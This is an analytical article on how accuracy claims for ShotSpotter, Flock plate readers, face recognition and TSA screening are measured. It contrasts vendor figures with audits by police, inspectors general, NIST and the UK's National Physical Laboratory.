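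Deborah Witzburg, the deputy inspector general, said the study "is not about technological accuracy, it's about operational value," according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021). The study raises serious doubts about that value. Only 2.1% of the alerts matched a documented police stop, and officers recovered guns in 152 of those cases. The staff also read 72 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but matched no alert. In 10 of them, officers cited the frequency of alerts in the area as part of the reason for a stop or a pat-down. Unverified alerts therefore helped justify searches of people with no known connection to any of them.

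Critics have often treated the study as a test of accuracy anyway. The digital rights group EFF (2021) quoted Witzburg's statement and still concluded that the technology was inaccurate. A University of Michigan (2026) briefing on Detroit says ShotSpotter increases the number of "false positive" reports, citing another Chicago study, which counted alerts that led to no record of a gun crime.

### New York's 87%

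New York police sort alerts into three groups. An alert is confirmed if officers find evidence such as ballistics, video, a victim or a witness, or if a 911 caller reported the shooting. It is unfounded if they decide that something else, such as firecrackers, made the noise. The rest are unconfirmed. The Comptroller's auditors used these records for June 2023:

| Outcome | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
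| Confirmed | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded | 47 | 5% |
| Total | 940 | 100% |

*New report shows NYPD responding to thousands of false alarms via ShotSpotter* (Joseph and Carrion, 2024) reports that Brad Lander, then the comptroller, said 87% of alerts "on average" sent officers to incidents that were not confirmed as shootings. The 87% figure is for June 2023. Across the eight months that the auditors sampled, the share ranged from 80% to 92%, and they cautioned against projecting their results to other months. The headline's "false alarms" also overstates the audit's findings, because police had identified another cause for only 47 of the 940 alerts.

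Those 47 false alerts still make up 5% of the total, about 14 times the 0.36% in Edgeworth's latest audit. At that pace, New York alone would have about 560 false alerts a year, while Edgeworth's rate implies about 970 in 2022 across all of SoundThinking's customers. Unless New York is very unusual, most of the false alerts that police recognize either aren't reported to the company or aren't counted as errors after its review.

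The police department objected that its records show only what officers found at first, and that later evidence might confirm more shootings. The department doesn't track these later confirmations, so nobody knows how many there are, if any. The auditors recommended a fuller evaluation before the city renewed the contract. The department refused, arguing that losing ShotSpotter might endanger the public.

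### The company's reply

SoundThinking answers the Chicago study by pointing out that missing evidence doesn't mean nobody fired a gun. Officers may arrive late or have little time to search. The shooter may have picked up the casings, and witnesses may have left or refused to talk. The company is right about this, so the 9% can't be read as the share of alerts caused by gunfire. But the cause of most alerts is still unknown, so this argument doesn't support the 97% figure either.

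The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal group, found that most ShotSpotter alerts in Chicago led to no police report. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* makes the same objection to this study, calling it "baseless and misleading" to treat the lack of a report as a measure of accuracy. Edgeworth's own figure depends on the lack of a customer complaint, which is no better as a measure.

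SoundThinking also argues that each alert is "digital evidence" of gunfire, with a time, a place and a recording. Outside experts could learn something from the recordings, but the company's decision to send an alert doesn't prove that the decision was right. The company adds that police would stop relying on a system that kept sending them on dead-end calls. However, officers usually can't tell a false alert from a real shot that left no trace, so their confidence is weak evidence of accuracy.

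A popular claim about unreported gunfire has a similar flaw. SoundThinking says about 90% of gunfire in Cleveland would have gone unreported without ShotSpotter, because only about 10% of alerts had a matching 911 call. That follows only if every alert was gunfire. If half the alerts were fireworks, and residents called only about real shots, they would have reported 20% of the gunfire. Edgeworth's audits open with a comparable figure of 88%, from a Brookings Institution study that also used ShotSpotter data.

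### Evaluations since 2025

Fayetteville, North Carolina, hired researchers at Duke University to study its first 18 months with ShotSpotter. In *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*, Gettleman and Kendall (2025) counted an alert as confirmed if police recorded any evidence, witness, victim, arrest or report. By this generous standard, police confirmed 320 of 975 alerts, or 33%. The rate was 67% when someone also called 911 and 24% when nobody did, perhaps because alerts without a call are more often false, or because people are more likely to call about shootings that leave more evidence. The researchers wrote that they could not assess the system's accuracy.

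The Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) gives a much higher figure. It classed 63% of alerts as "productive," but this includes calls that officers closed as needing no report, the most common outcome. The table shows how much the percentage depends on the definition.

| Alerts | What counts as a success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2020–21 | A code for a probable gun crime | 10.9% of recorded outcomes |
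| New York, June 2023 | A shooting that police confirmed | 13% |
| Fayetteville, 2023–25 | Any evidence, person found or report | 33% |
| Pittsburgh, 2018–23 | An arrest, a report or "no report needed" | 63% |
| All customers, 2022 | No error that a customer reported and the company accepted | 97.63% |

Data from Fayetteville and Pittsburgh also allow a comparison between ShotSpotter alerts and 911 calls, which is fairer to ShotSpotter than a confirmation rate alone. In Pittsburgh, officers closed 25% of alerts and 24% of gunfire calls as unfounded. In Fayetteville, about 18% of both alerts and calls led to an incident number, but 5.8% of calls matched a recorded crime against a person, compared with 1.5% of alerts. Gunfire reports in general have low confirmation rates, which partly explains ShotSpotter's. But callers also mistake fireworks for gunshots, so an alert can be as reliable as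 a call and still often be wrong.

In the most favorable recent study, Cleveland State University researchers found ShotSpotter reliable in identifying when and where someone fired a gun, according to Government Technology's *Report Finds ShotSpotter Results Mixed for Cleveland Police*. The same study found that the "vast majority" of alerts led to no evidence collection, according to Signal Cleveland. The reliability finding therefore can't rest on physical evidence for most alerts, and neither article explains what the researchers compared the alerts with.

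### Measuring it directly

A live-fire test would measure how many gunshots ShotSpotter misses. Testers would fire different guns at chosen times and places, without warning the company's reviewers, and count the alerts. They would also set off firecrackers and count how many the system reported as gunshots. Researchers ran a field trial with test shots on an early version of ShotSpotter, but those results don't establish how accurate the system is with today's software, microphones and reviewers.

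*SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, argues that the company largely ignored validation testing and error-rate analysis. In its response to Campaign Zero, SoundThinking rejects the charge that it has never published validation results. The evaluations in Fayetteville and Pittsburgh relied on police records. A University of Chicago study drew criticism in July 2026 because it did not look at gunshots, according to The College Fix's *UChicago study on faults of gunshot detection tool faces criticism* (2026). The Associated Press found that the system had missed gunfire right under its microphones and had mistaken backfiring cars for shots, as Babwin recounts, but these cases don't show how often either error happens.

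Without ground truth, police records can only set limits on alert precision. If the officers' findings in New York in June 2023 were right, between 13% and 95% of the alerts were real shootings. A city could narrow that range cheaply by picking 200 unexplained alerts at random and having detectives return in daylight to search for casings, collect doorbell video and talk to residents. Some alerts would remain unexplained, but the city would have a far better estimate than complaints or officers' initial findings can provide.

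Cities have kept making decisions without such an estimate. Cape Town stopped using ShotSpotter in mid-2026, a decade after its first pilot, and allAfrica's *Did Cape Town's Gunshot Detection System Work?* (2026) concludes that what it achieved is still unclear. Detroit's council voted five to four in June 2026 to renew a $2.1 million contract, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026). Chicago, which stopped using ShotSpotter more than two years ago, is revising its plan to test gunshot detection technology, as CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* reports. The city could require participating vendors to accept unannounced test shots, which is much easier to demand before signing a contract than after.

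## Flock's license plate readers

A license plate reader sends a photograph with each alert, so a dispatcher can usually see within seconds whether the software read the plate correctly. Police can't check a gunshot alert this quickly. Flock Safety, founded in 2017, first sold its readers to homeowners' associations and now has about 7,000 US law enforcement agencies as customers, according to Security Management's *Clocking Flock*. It advertises accuracy of over 96%. Police in Roseville, California, reviewed two years of Flock's alerts and found that the software had misread the plate in 71% of them. Both figures can be correct, because Flock's is the share of individual characters read correctly across all plates, while the police figure is the share of alerts in which the plate was misread.

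### From photograph to alert

Flock leases solar-powered cameras mounted on roadside poles. The cameras photograph each passing vehicle, and software converts the plate to text and identifies the issuing state and the vehicle's make and color. The system then checks the result against "hotlists" and sends an alert if it finds a match, according to Flock Safety's *A Guide to Benchmarking Fixed LPR Solutions* (2026).

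Hot lists are mostly government records of stolen cars, vehicles linked to crimes and missing people. Some entries stay on the lists after they are no longer needed. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) explains that an entry on California's state list stays there until the agency that made it removes it. The county sheriff's entries also don't expire automatically, but the city police department's manual entries expire after three days.

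The software also has settings that trade misses against false alerts, as a scanner's threshold does. Flock withholds low-confidence reads, according to its *License Plate Reader Policy*. This prevents some false alerts, but a stolen car with a muddy plate may pass without triggering an alert. A matching rule that accepts partial plates reduces misses but causes more false alerts.

### From 96% of characters to whole plates

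*Vehicle Recognition Software for Investigation-grade LPR* (Lieberman, 2026), an article on Flock's website, claims that the company's cameras capture over 99% of plates in clear and rainy weather and over 98% at dawn and dusk. It also claims over 96% "OCR accuracy" (optical character recognition, the conversion of an image to text) and over 97% accuracy for the issuing state. The article doesn't explain whether the 96% counts characters or whole plates, and it gives no sample size or test method. Business Insider, quoted at length in Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026), reports the 96% as a share of characters "in optimal conditions."

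An officer needs the whole plate. The table shows what happens to the 96% if every error is independent of the others.

| What has to go right | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One character | 0.96 | 96% |
| All seven characters | 0.96 to the 7th power | 75% |
| All seven characters and the state | 0.75 × 0.97 | 73% |
| The same, and the camera captures the plate at all | 0.73 × 0.98 | 71% |

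A buyer who reads "96% accurate" probably doesn't expect a wrong character on one plate in four. The actual share of misread plates is probably lower than that, because errors are likely to cluster on the same plates. Mud, glare or a tinted cover can spoil several characters at once, while the software may read a clean plate in good light without error.

The share of characters read correctly leaves a wide range for the share of plates read correctly. At 96% character accuracy, the software misreads 28 of the 700 characters on 100 seven-character plates. It reads 72 plates correctly if each error falls on a different plate, and 96 if all the errors fall on four plates.

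Flock has also claimed that its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates that pass, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). For seven-character plates, that matches a character accuracy of exactly 96% only if misread plates have four wrong characters on average. It also matches a character accuracy of 99% with independent errors, since 0.99 to the 7th power is about 93%, and 99% is consistent with "over 96%." Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* notes that Flock's claims have ranged from 93% to 99% at various times. A police chief can't tell whether these claims conflict without knowing what each one measures.

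### Two different figures of 71%

The 71% at the bottom of the table comes from Red Banyan's *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, an article by a public relations firm. By coincidence, it matches the figure from Roseville. The calculated 71% is a success rate, and the police department's 71% is an error rate:

| | Calculated from Flock's claims | Found by Roseville police |
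|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Plates read fully right | Alerts with a misread plate |
| Out of what | All passing vehicles | Alerts for stolen or felony vehicles |
| The other 29% | Plates missed or misread | Alerts with a correct match |

Red Banyan calls its result the share of reads that are fully correct, but that share should be 73%, because a plate the camera never captured isn't a read. The match with Roseville depends on using the 98% capture rate for dawn and dusk. The daytime rate of 99% gives 72%.

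### What Roseville's police found

In a message to residents, the Roseville Police Department published its analysis of the 1,427 alerts Flock sent in 2023 and 2024, about two a day. Of these, 1,011 were misreads and 416 were correct matches, so 29% of the alerts were correct. None of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest.

This is stronger evidence than most field results in the industry. The photographs are good ground truth for the characters on each plate, and a department has little reason to make its own purchase look bad. The results still don't show Flock's read accuracy in Roseville, because the department didn't report how many plates its cameras read. They also don't show how many wanted cars passed without an alert. Techdirt mentions at least two cases in which the system failed to produce a record of a suspect's vehicle.

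The department told residents that the 71% applies only to automated alerts, not to manual searches, which officers use more often. The figure does describe only alerts, but searches rely on the same software to read plates. If the software has stored a 7 as a 2, a search for the correct plate may find nothing, leaving the officer with no photograph in which to see the mistake.

Flock blamed a "particularly unique deployment." Roseville had asked for cameras that photograph only the backs of vehicles, to avoid capturing faces, and its older hardware was mounted higher and farther from the road than Flock recommends. Height and distance could well reduce accuracy, since they leave fewer pixels for each character and a steeper angle. But Flock's subscription normally includes installation and maintenance, so the company presumably knew about this setup while it kept sending alerts. Flock also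 said performance had improved significantly, which the department disputed. Roseville was still using the cameras in October 2026, when residents met to discuss their objections, according to CBS News' *Roseville residents raise privacy concerns over Flock license plate reader cameras*.

Flock's website also states that police flag only nine of every million vehicle alerts as inaccurate, a figure that Security Management could not verify. At that rate, Flock would have to send about 112 million alerts before customers flagged as many errors as Roseville counted in two years. The claim might still be literally true because, like SoundThinking's 97% figure, it depends on customers reporting errors. A dispatcher who sees a wrong plate can ignore the alert, and Flock would not count the error. In an email to Roseville, a Flock product manager described building tools to detect missed cars so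 that "we do not need to rely on customers to tell us."

### Why so many alerts were wrong

Few passing cars are on a hot list, so even a tiny false alarm rate can swamp the correct alerts, as it does with gun scanners. Cameras operated by the Los Angeles police read plates 210.6 million times in August and September 2025. Over the same two months, alerts in patrol cars led officers to 337 stolen vehicles, or one for every 625,000 reads. The real share of wanted cars must be higher, because officers didn't follow up every alert and the count leaves out other uses of the cameras. (The patrol car cameras came from Axon and Motorola, so these results say nothing about Flock's accuracy.)

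Suppose a million cars pass a camera, 100 of them are on a list, and the software reads 75% of plates correctly. If an alert requires an exact match, the police get 75 correct alerts. The software also misreads about 250,000 plates that aren't on the list, but nearly all of those misreads match nothing on it. If 182 of them, or one in 1,370, matched a listed plate by chance, the false alarm rate would be only 0.018%, but just 29% of alerts would be correct, as in Roseville.

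The next table keeps that one-in-1,370 chance and changes the read accuracy.

| Plates read fully right | Correct alerts | False alerts | Alert precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75 | 182 | 29% |
| 93% | 93 | 51 | 65% |
| 99% | 99 | 7 | 93% |

A vendor can't blame low precision on the rarity of wanted cars alone, because more accurate reading would raise precision a great deal. Rarity reduces false alerts as well as true ones. A harmless car causes a false alert only if its misread plate matches one on the list, and a shorter list makes that less likely. If a misread were no more likely to match the list than a passing car was to be on it, the camera in the example would send only 25 false alerts, and its precision would be 75%, the same as its read accuracy.

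In the example with Roseville's precision, a misread is about seven times as likely to match the hot list as a passing car is to be on it. One plausible reason is that hot lists cover the whole state and beyond, so a misread can match the plates of many cars that never come near Roseville. Lenient matching would add more false alerts. A local car with an easily misread plate could also set off a false alert every time it passed a camera.

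A correctly read plate can still produce a wrong alert. In addition to the 337 recoveries, the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General found 161 alerts in which the camera read the plate correctly but the car was not stolen. Those alerts made up about a third of the two groups combined. Some of Roseville's 416 correct matches may also have been cars that nobody was looking for anymore.

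### A stop in Minnesota and the duty to check

The Institute for Justice, a law firm that represents residents suing San Jose and Norfolk over their plate readers, has collected reports of innocent drivers whom police stopped or arrested after an alert. Its review initially found at least 27 cases since 2018. Machine errors caused about a third of the mistakes, and human errors the rest. In nearly two-thirds of the cases, officers pointed guns at people before realizing the mistake. The cases come from news reports and court records, so they can't show how often an alert leads to a wrongful stop.

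In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, detained a car journalist and his wife outside a Kohl's store after tracking him for several days. He was driving a Range Rover test car. Another writer had a similar experience in Nebraska that month. Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026) quotes a Flock representative explaining why the system matched a car writer's plate, 34 10 DTM, with a hot list entry for 34 DTM. Flock had set up the system to accept partial matches because police sometimes have only part of a plate. The representative said Flock tries to train officers to compare the plate they are looking for with the one they see.

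Character accuracy figures don't measure this kind of error, because the software would still have sent the alert if it had read every character on the car correctly. Flock can fairly argue that police asked for partial matches and that an officer who compared the two plates would have seen the difference. Flock also tells users in its written policy to confirm the software's reading before acting on it.

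Flock's advice to check alerts helps drivers only if police departments follow it. Roseville shows that checking can work. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the hot list entry and asks the agency that listed the car whether the car is still wanted. Officers must then see the plate and read it back to the dispatcher before they stop anyone. These steps caught all 1,011 misreads, and the call to the other agency can also catch an outdated entry. But Roseville's staff had to check more than two wrong alerts for every right one.

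### A test that any customer could run

Outside testers have had little chance to examine the hardware. ACLU of Minnesota's *Communities Should Reject Surveillance Products Whose Makers Won't Allow Them to Be* criticizes Flock for refusing to let IPVM obtain one of its readers, although IPVM had tested all of Flock's major competitors. Security consultant Jon Polly told Security Management that he doubts Flock's accuracy claims. He thinks its cameras depend heavily on light and weather and can't accurately capture fast-moving vehicles.

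Flock encourages customers to run trials. Its benchmarking guide recommends mounting two vendors' cameras side by side over the same lanes, testing them at night and in rain, and having people who are new to both systems judge the results. This is sensible advice, but the guide's list of things to measure leaves out alert precision, which was the problem in Roseville.

A police department could fill most of the gap without Flock's help. A clerk could pick 1,000 stored photographs at random, type in each plate without looking at the software's reading, and compare the two. If the software had read 75% of the plates completely correctly, that figure would be accurate to within about three percentage points. The photographs of misread plates would also show whether mud, distance or similar characters caused the errors. The department would need a separate video of the same road to count vehicles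 that the camera never recorded. It could calculate alert precision from its dispatch records, as Roseville did.

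## Government testing of face recognition and airport screening

Flock refused to let an outside publication test its license plate readers, but developers of face recognition software have submitted hundreds of algorithms to NIST, the US standards institute, which runs them on its own photographs and publishes the error rates. In Britain, a government laboratory has tested the face search that police use on their national database, but the government withheld the findings for more than a year and a half. Auditors at the US Department of Homeland Security carry mock weapons through airport checkpoints to test whether the screening detects them, and the results are secret.

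### How NIST tests an algorithm

A developer sends NIST compiled software, which NIST can run but can't read. NIST runs it on collections of photographs and lists the results next to the developer's name, according to NIST (2020). For many years NIST called this testing program the Face Recognition Vendor Test. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, it has since split the program in two, and the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation now covers identity verification.

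The developer never receives the photographs, which testers call hidden test data. This mostly prevents the problem that Phillips and colleagues described, in which engineers tune a system to one set of examples. A developer that submits several versions still learns from each score what works on the hidden photographs, and it can advertise the version that did best partly by luck. With large collections of photographs, neither effect should change a score much.

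The simplest task is to compare two photographs and decide whether they show the same person, as an automatic passport gate does. NIST reports two error rates for it:

- The false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that the software fails to match. It is a miss rate.
- The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the software wrongly matches. It is a false alarm rate.

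NIST compares developers' miss rates at a fixed false match rate, so a vendor can't combine the best figures from different settings. Results from March 2026 cover more than 350 algorithms and use a default false match rate of one in a million. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that Iris ID, a newcomer, ranked 112th on border photographs with a miss rate of 1.08%.

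A police search is harder because the software compares one face with a whole database. If each comparison had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a search of 19 million photographs would return about 19 wrong people. NIST therefore tests searches separately and counts errors per search. In July 2024, one of NEC's algorithms missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024).

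Errors are much more common for some groups of people than for others. NIST's 2019 report on the subject measured the differences for nearly 200 algorithms. In March 2025 even the best-performing system wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), which cites the Federation of American Scientists. (CaraComp sells face comparison software. The same page quotes an unnamed customer on its "99.5% accuracy," with no explanation of what the figure measures.)

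A large ratio between two groups' error rates can come from small error rates. If the false match rate for the men was one in a million, the rate for the women would be about one in 2,800, which might be tolerable at a passport gate but not in a search of millions of photographs. Software from Cognitec, a German developer, has a false match rate of 0.5% for West African women aged 65 and over, down from 1.9% in 2018, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. At that rate, it would wrongly match one in every 200 pairs of different women.

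### What NIST's scores leave out

Most of the tested algorithms are prototypes from companies' research laboratories, so a customer may be running a different one. British police were still using an old version of Cognitec's software in 2025, and police in New South Wales, Australia, licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011 and never updated it. Cognitec's latest score therefore did not measure the performance of either force's system.

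NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* describes a round that used some difficult photographs, including profile views, webcam photos and "wild" images, as well as mugshots. But a police force needs to know how the software handles its own photographs, which may be poor, and better software can't fully make up for a bad photograph in the database. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a "sizeable portion" of the custody images Scottish police collected between 2019 and 2024 are unusable for face matching.

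These tests also use stored photographs, not live cameras. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) describes a trial on London's railways in which police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces. The scans did not lead directly to any arrests. They produced one false match, which is an excellent false alarm rate, but the trial couldn't measure misses.

NIST's scores also can't show what an officer will do with a match. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (Science & Technology in Policing, 2023) says London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police already knew from NIST that they were using a high-performing algorithm. They still hired Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to test how it performed in police use, including with live cameras. NPL has since tested Corsight's Apollo 4, another live system.

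### NIST's results as evidence against IntelliVision

IntelliVision, a California company, makes face recognition software that lets people open their home security panel by looking at it. Between 2018 and 2024 it advertised "one of the highest accuracy rates on the market" and "zero gender or racial bias," which it credited to training on "millions of faces," according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. In December 2024 the FTC filed a complaint alleging that IntelliVision had no evidence for the claims about accuracy and bias.

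The FTC used error rates published by NIST to show that, contrary to the company's claim, IntelliVision's algorithm was not among the most accurate. Regulators usually struggle to disprove such claims because they would have to test competitors' products too, but NIST had already tested those, along with the algorithm IntelliVision submitted. The FTC had no such public ranking for Evolv's scanner and had to rely partly on incidents at schools.

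The claim about training data was also false, according to the FTC. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that the company had used images of about 100,000 people. Millions of pictures can come from 100,000 people, but a hundred pictures of one woman do little to teach software how she differs from other women. A large training set also isn't evidence of equal error rates. Only a test that compares groups can provide that evidence, and no test can establish that bias is exactly zero, because a limited number of trials could miss a small difference.

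IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The order, which the FTC made final in January 2025, bars the company from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or its performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones. The company may claim that its software is unbiased only if it has "competent and reliable testing," according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech's Unbacked Claims* (2024). In its complaint, the FTC also said IntelliVision lacked adequate support for its claim that nobody could fool the software with a photo or video.

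The case depended on IntelliVision having entered a voluntary test. If a vendor makes the same claims but never submits its software, there is no public score to check them against, so a customer should treat a missing score as a warning.

### The face search on Britain's police database

British police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera or a phone, and Cognitec's software returns a list of similar faces. A trained operator and an investigating officer are then supposed to check the list and look for other evidence.

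The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to test the software. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the method. The testers had pictures of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and about 180,000 real custody photographs. They ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's photograph in the database and 3,914 without it. The detection rate is the share of the 3,513 searches that returned the right person, and the false alarm rate is the share of the 3,914 searches that returned anyone.

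With no minimum similarity score, or threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches (99.9%). But it then always returns a list, so every search for someone who isn't in the database produces only wrong people. The table shows the results when NPL set a threshold. The groups refer to the person in the submitted picture.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate, everyone | White women | Asian people | Black men | Black women |
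|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 18.6% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 43.7% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

The absolute false match rates are a better guide to how many people the errors affect than the ratio emphasized in press coverage. At a threshold of 0.80, the software gave false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women, but that ratio is unreliable because the 0.1% rate for white women probably represents a single false match. At 0.70, the ratio is only about five, but the difference between the two rates is 57 percentage points, compared with 10 at 0.80.

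A false match harms someone in the database who is not the person in the submitted picture but whom police may then treat as a suspect. This is usually someone of the same sex and ethnic group as the person police are looking for. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) estimated who would be falsely matched at the top of the list if police searched for each demographic group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests but 9% of the false top matches at a threshold of 0.70. NPL also found that the mix of people police search for can affect the outcome more than the software's bias does.

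At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches in the test but missed 13% of Black people, 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people. No setting in the table makes both error rates equal across all the groups.

NPL's photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, and its database was less than 1% of the size of the real one. A larger database contains more lookalikes. If every photograph had the same small chance of a false match, a false alarm rate of 2.7% with 180,000 photographs would rise to about 94% with 19 million. The actual increase is probably smaller, because false matches cluster on certain faces and blurred pictures tend not to look much like anyone, but the test can't show how large it is.

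### What the police did about the threshold

The Home Office received NPL's initial findings in March 2024, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026, *Police*). Police chiefs learned of the bias that September and ordered forces to use a higher threshold. They reversed the order a month later because forces complained of getting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from internal documents that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%.

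The police objection matters because a search that returns nothing can leave a rapist unidentified, but whether it was right depends on how many of the lost matches were correct. If the higher threshold was 0.90 and NPL's detection rates held for real police pictures, about 15% of searches were for someone in the database (0.14 ÷ 0.919), and nearly three-quarters of the searches that had returned a match at the old setting had returned only wrong people. In that case, the police lost very few correct matches. But security camera pictures are worse than NPL's, and a blurred picture of the right person may well score below 0.90. If every lost match was correct, police using the higher threshold missed three-quarters of the people they could have found.

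Checking a sample of the lost matches would have shown which account was more accurate. The documents described by Wilding and Boffey instead record a complaint that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit." A fall in the number of matches is weak evidence that useful matches were lost, because false and correct matches look equally promising at first.

The Home Office published NPL's report on December 4, 2025, with its own summary. According to the summary, the software finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches at the threshold police use. The summary gives no false alarm rate and says only that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software is more likely to incorrectly return people from some groups. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what the threshold was. In NPL's table, though, the detection rate reaches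 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who isn't in the database returns somebody else.

NPL was independent of Cognitec, but the Home Office commissioned the test, was responsible for the system and decided when to publish. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the data protection regulator about the bias until the week before, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

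The Home Office's main defense is that trained people check every result. NPL did not test those checks, but police inspectors examined them at the Home Office's request and reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead, and that officers relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases. Some users also submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. The inspectors found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

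As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned because of a false match. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that the technology had been "deployed into operational policing without adequate safeguards in place." In the year to March 2026, police made 291,341 searches and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's account of the inspection. The share was 56% in 2024, and the account doesn't explain the increase. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* announced new legislation and an independent watchdog.

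### A perfect score for the replacement

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia, a French company. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the software found the right person in all 3,513 searches and returned no false matches when the threshold was set between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's own scale. Outside that range, accuracy differed between demographic groups. At a much higher threshold, for example, it found 95% of Black men but 90% of Black women.

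A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias." The department more accurately wrote in its summary that police can use the algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation." That condition matters because a force that wants more leads can lower the threshold again, as happened in 2024.

The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. NPL used the same 401 volunteers, and only 60 were Black women. It is safer to count women than pictures, because several pictures of one woman are not independent trials. With no false matches among 60 women, the 3 ÷ n rule implies that up to 5% of Black women could still produce one. A perfect score also means the test is now too easy to show whether another algorithm is better. NPL had used the same photographs since 2022, and it would learn more from blurred security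 camera pictures and a database closer in size to the real one.

### Covert tests at US airports

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security directly measures how often airport checkpoints miss threats by sending auditors through them with simulated weapons or explosives. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, doesn't tell its screeners that a test is under way. The failure rate therefore reflects a checkpoint's staff and procedures as well as its machines.

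In 2015, auditors from the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) tested screening at eight airports. John Roth, then the inspector general, called the results "disappointing and troubling" and blamed the technology, human error and TSA's procedures, according to The Washington Times (2015). Roth told Congress that the results were secret (DHS OIG, 2015). According to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, TSA's own covert tests had produced similar results, so the agency knew about the problem before the auditors arrived.

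The only publicly known failure rates came from leaks. In June 2015 ABC News reported that screeners had missed the mock weapon or bomb in 67 of 70 tests, or 96%. Even allowing for chance, that result implies a true miss rate of at least 88%. After another round in 2017, a source told ABC News that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark." The two figures are 11 and nine years old, and TSA has changed its equipment and procedures since. They also overstate the risk from an ordinary traveler who forgets a pistol in a bag, because auditors hide things carefully. And they don't show how much of the failure was due to the machines, so they are little help in judging any manufacturer's accuracy claims.

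Official summaries give no rates, so readers can't tell how often screeners missed test items or whether they had improved. DHS OIG (2017) states that auditors "identified vulnerabilities" in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, and made eight recommendations. DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) uses almost the same words about checked bags and makes three recommendations.

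Auditors finished their latest known checkpoint report in November 2025. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that they questioned whether machines could detect threats hidden in shoes, which passengers have been allowed to keep on since 2025. The Department of Homeland Security classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited access to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. Then-Secretary Kristi Noem testified that the department had carried out all the recommendations. In March 2026 the inspector general wrote that his office had received no evidence of this, and the recommendations remained unresolved.

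### Secret photographs and secret results

NIST keeps its test photographs secret, which makes its published scores more credible because developers can't prepare for them. Airport auditors also have to hide their methods, or screeners would learn to look for the test items. The auditors' decision to keep their results secret is separate, and it doesn't make the tests more accurate.

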